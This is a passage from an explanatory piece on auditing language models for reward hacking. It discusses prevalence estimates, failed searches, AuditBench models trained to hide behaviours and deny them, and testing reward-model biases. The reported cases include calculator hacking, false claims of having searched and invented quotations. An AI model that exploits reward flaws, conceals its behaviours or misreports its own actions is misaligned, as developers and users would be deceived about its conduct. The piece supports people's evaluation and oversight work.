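One confirmed example proves that a policy can behave badly, but not that it often does. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes this criticism of research that deliberately looks for bad behaviour, and adds that many examples have innocent explanations, such as conflicting instructions. Petri's scores don't establish how common a behaviour is either, because they depend on how many of the seed instructions could provoke it. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores only to compare models.

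Resampling gives a developer part of what is needed to estimate how common a behaviour is. For each pattern in WeirdChat, the researchers drew many new answers to the prompts that the search had found, and the pattern's rate ranged from about 1 per cent to almost every time. The developer also needs to know how often users send such prompts. If a category makes up 0.1 per cent of real conversations and 30 per cent of the answers are bad, the behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 conversations, about as often as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. Categories make this calculation possible because a developer can count the real conversations that fit a description, whereas an exact prompt may never recur.

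A failed search is harder to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, because an investigator's prompts are not a random sample of what users send. Ten thousand failed attempts may all be variations on the same idea. How much a failure should reduce suspicion of an exploit depends on how likely the search was to find the exploit if it existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a policy has a certain exploit. A failed search lowers that chance to 9 per cent if the search would find the exploit nine times out of ten, but only to 47 per cent if it would find it one time in ten.

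Developers can estimate this success rate by searching models with known faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. Success at finding the behaviour varied greatly with how the researchers had trained it into the model. A search that finds planted faults may therefore miss an exploit that arose through ordinary reward training.

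An investigator also finds only what someone told it to look for or what its judge can recognise. A search for deception would not have reported goblin metaphors, even if it elicited many. A judge that sees only the final answer would miss calculator hacking.

### From a reward bias to a test of the policy

An investigator can search the reward to learn what to look for. But a reward model may have many biases that no policy ever learns, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer must choose which to test first. Features that the policy already produces may be a good place to start, because exposure predicted the first exploit in the mathematics experiment.

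None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, but 15 per cent of the answers to questions about invented events falsely claimed to have carried out a search. The automated search listed these false claims among its 17 candidate biases. Suppose both features had the same 0.41-point lead in reward and triple spaces started at one answer in a million. Under KL-penalised training, the best policy would use triple spaces in most answers only if the penalty weight β were below about 0.03. For false claims of a search, β would only need to be below about 0.2. Testing for the false claims is therefore more urgent, although triple spaces are a more surprising discovery.

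The developer can choose prompts from the topic where the search found the bias. Invented quotations from officials appeared in 1.6 per cent of the sampled answers to questions about made-up events. If training raised this rate to 10 per cent, a developer would need to ask each version of the model about 120 such questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The grader would have to check whether the quotations are real.

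An investigator can then look for other prompts that elicit the same fault, in case the exploit has spread beyond the topic where the reward encourages it. The developer can also start from a fault in the policy and check whether the reward caused it. If an investigator finds that a model unexpectedly answers in Russian, the developer can translate the answers into English and have the reward model score both versions. Consistently higher scores for the Russian versions would suggest that the reward is a cause. Equal scores would suggest a different cause, such as the examples used for fine-tuning.
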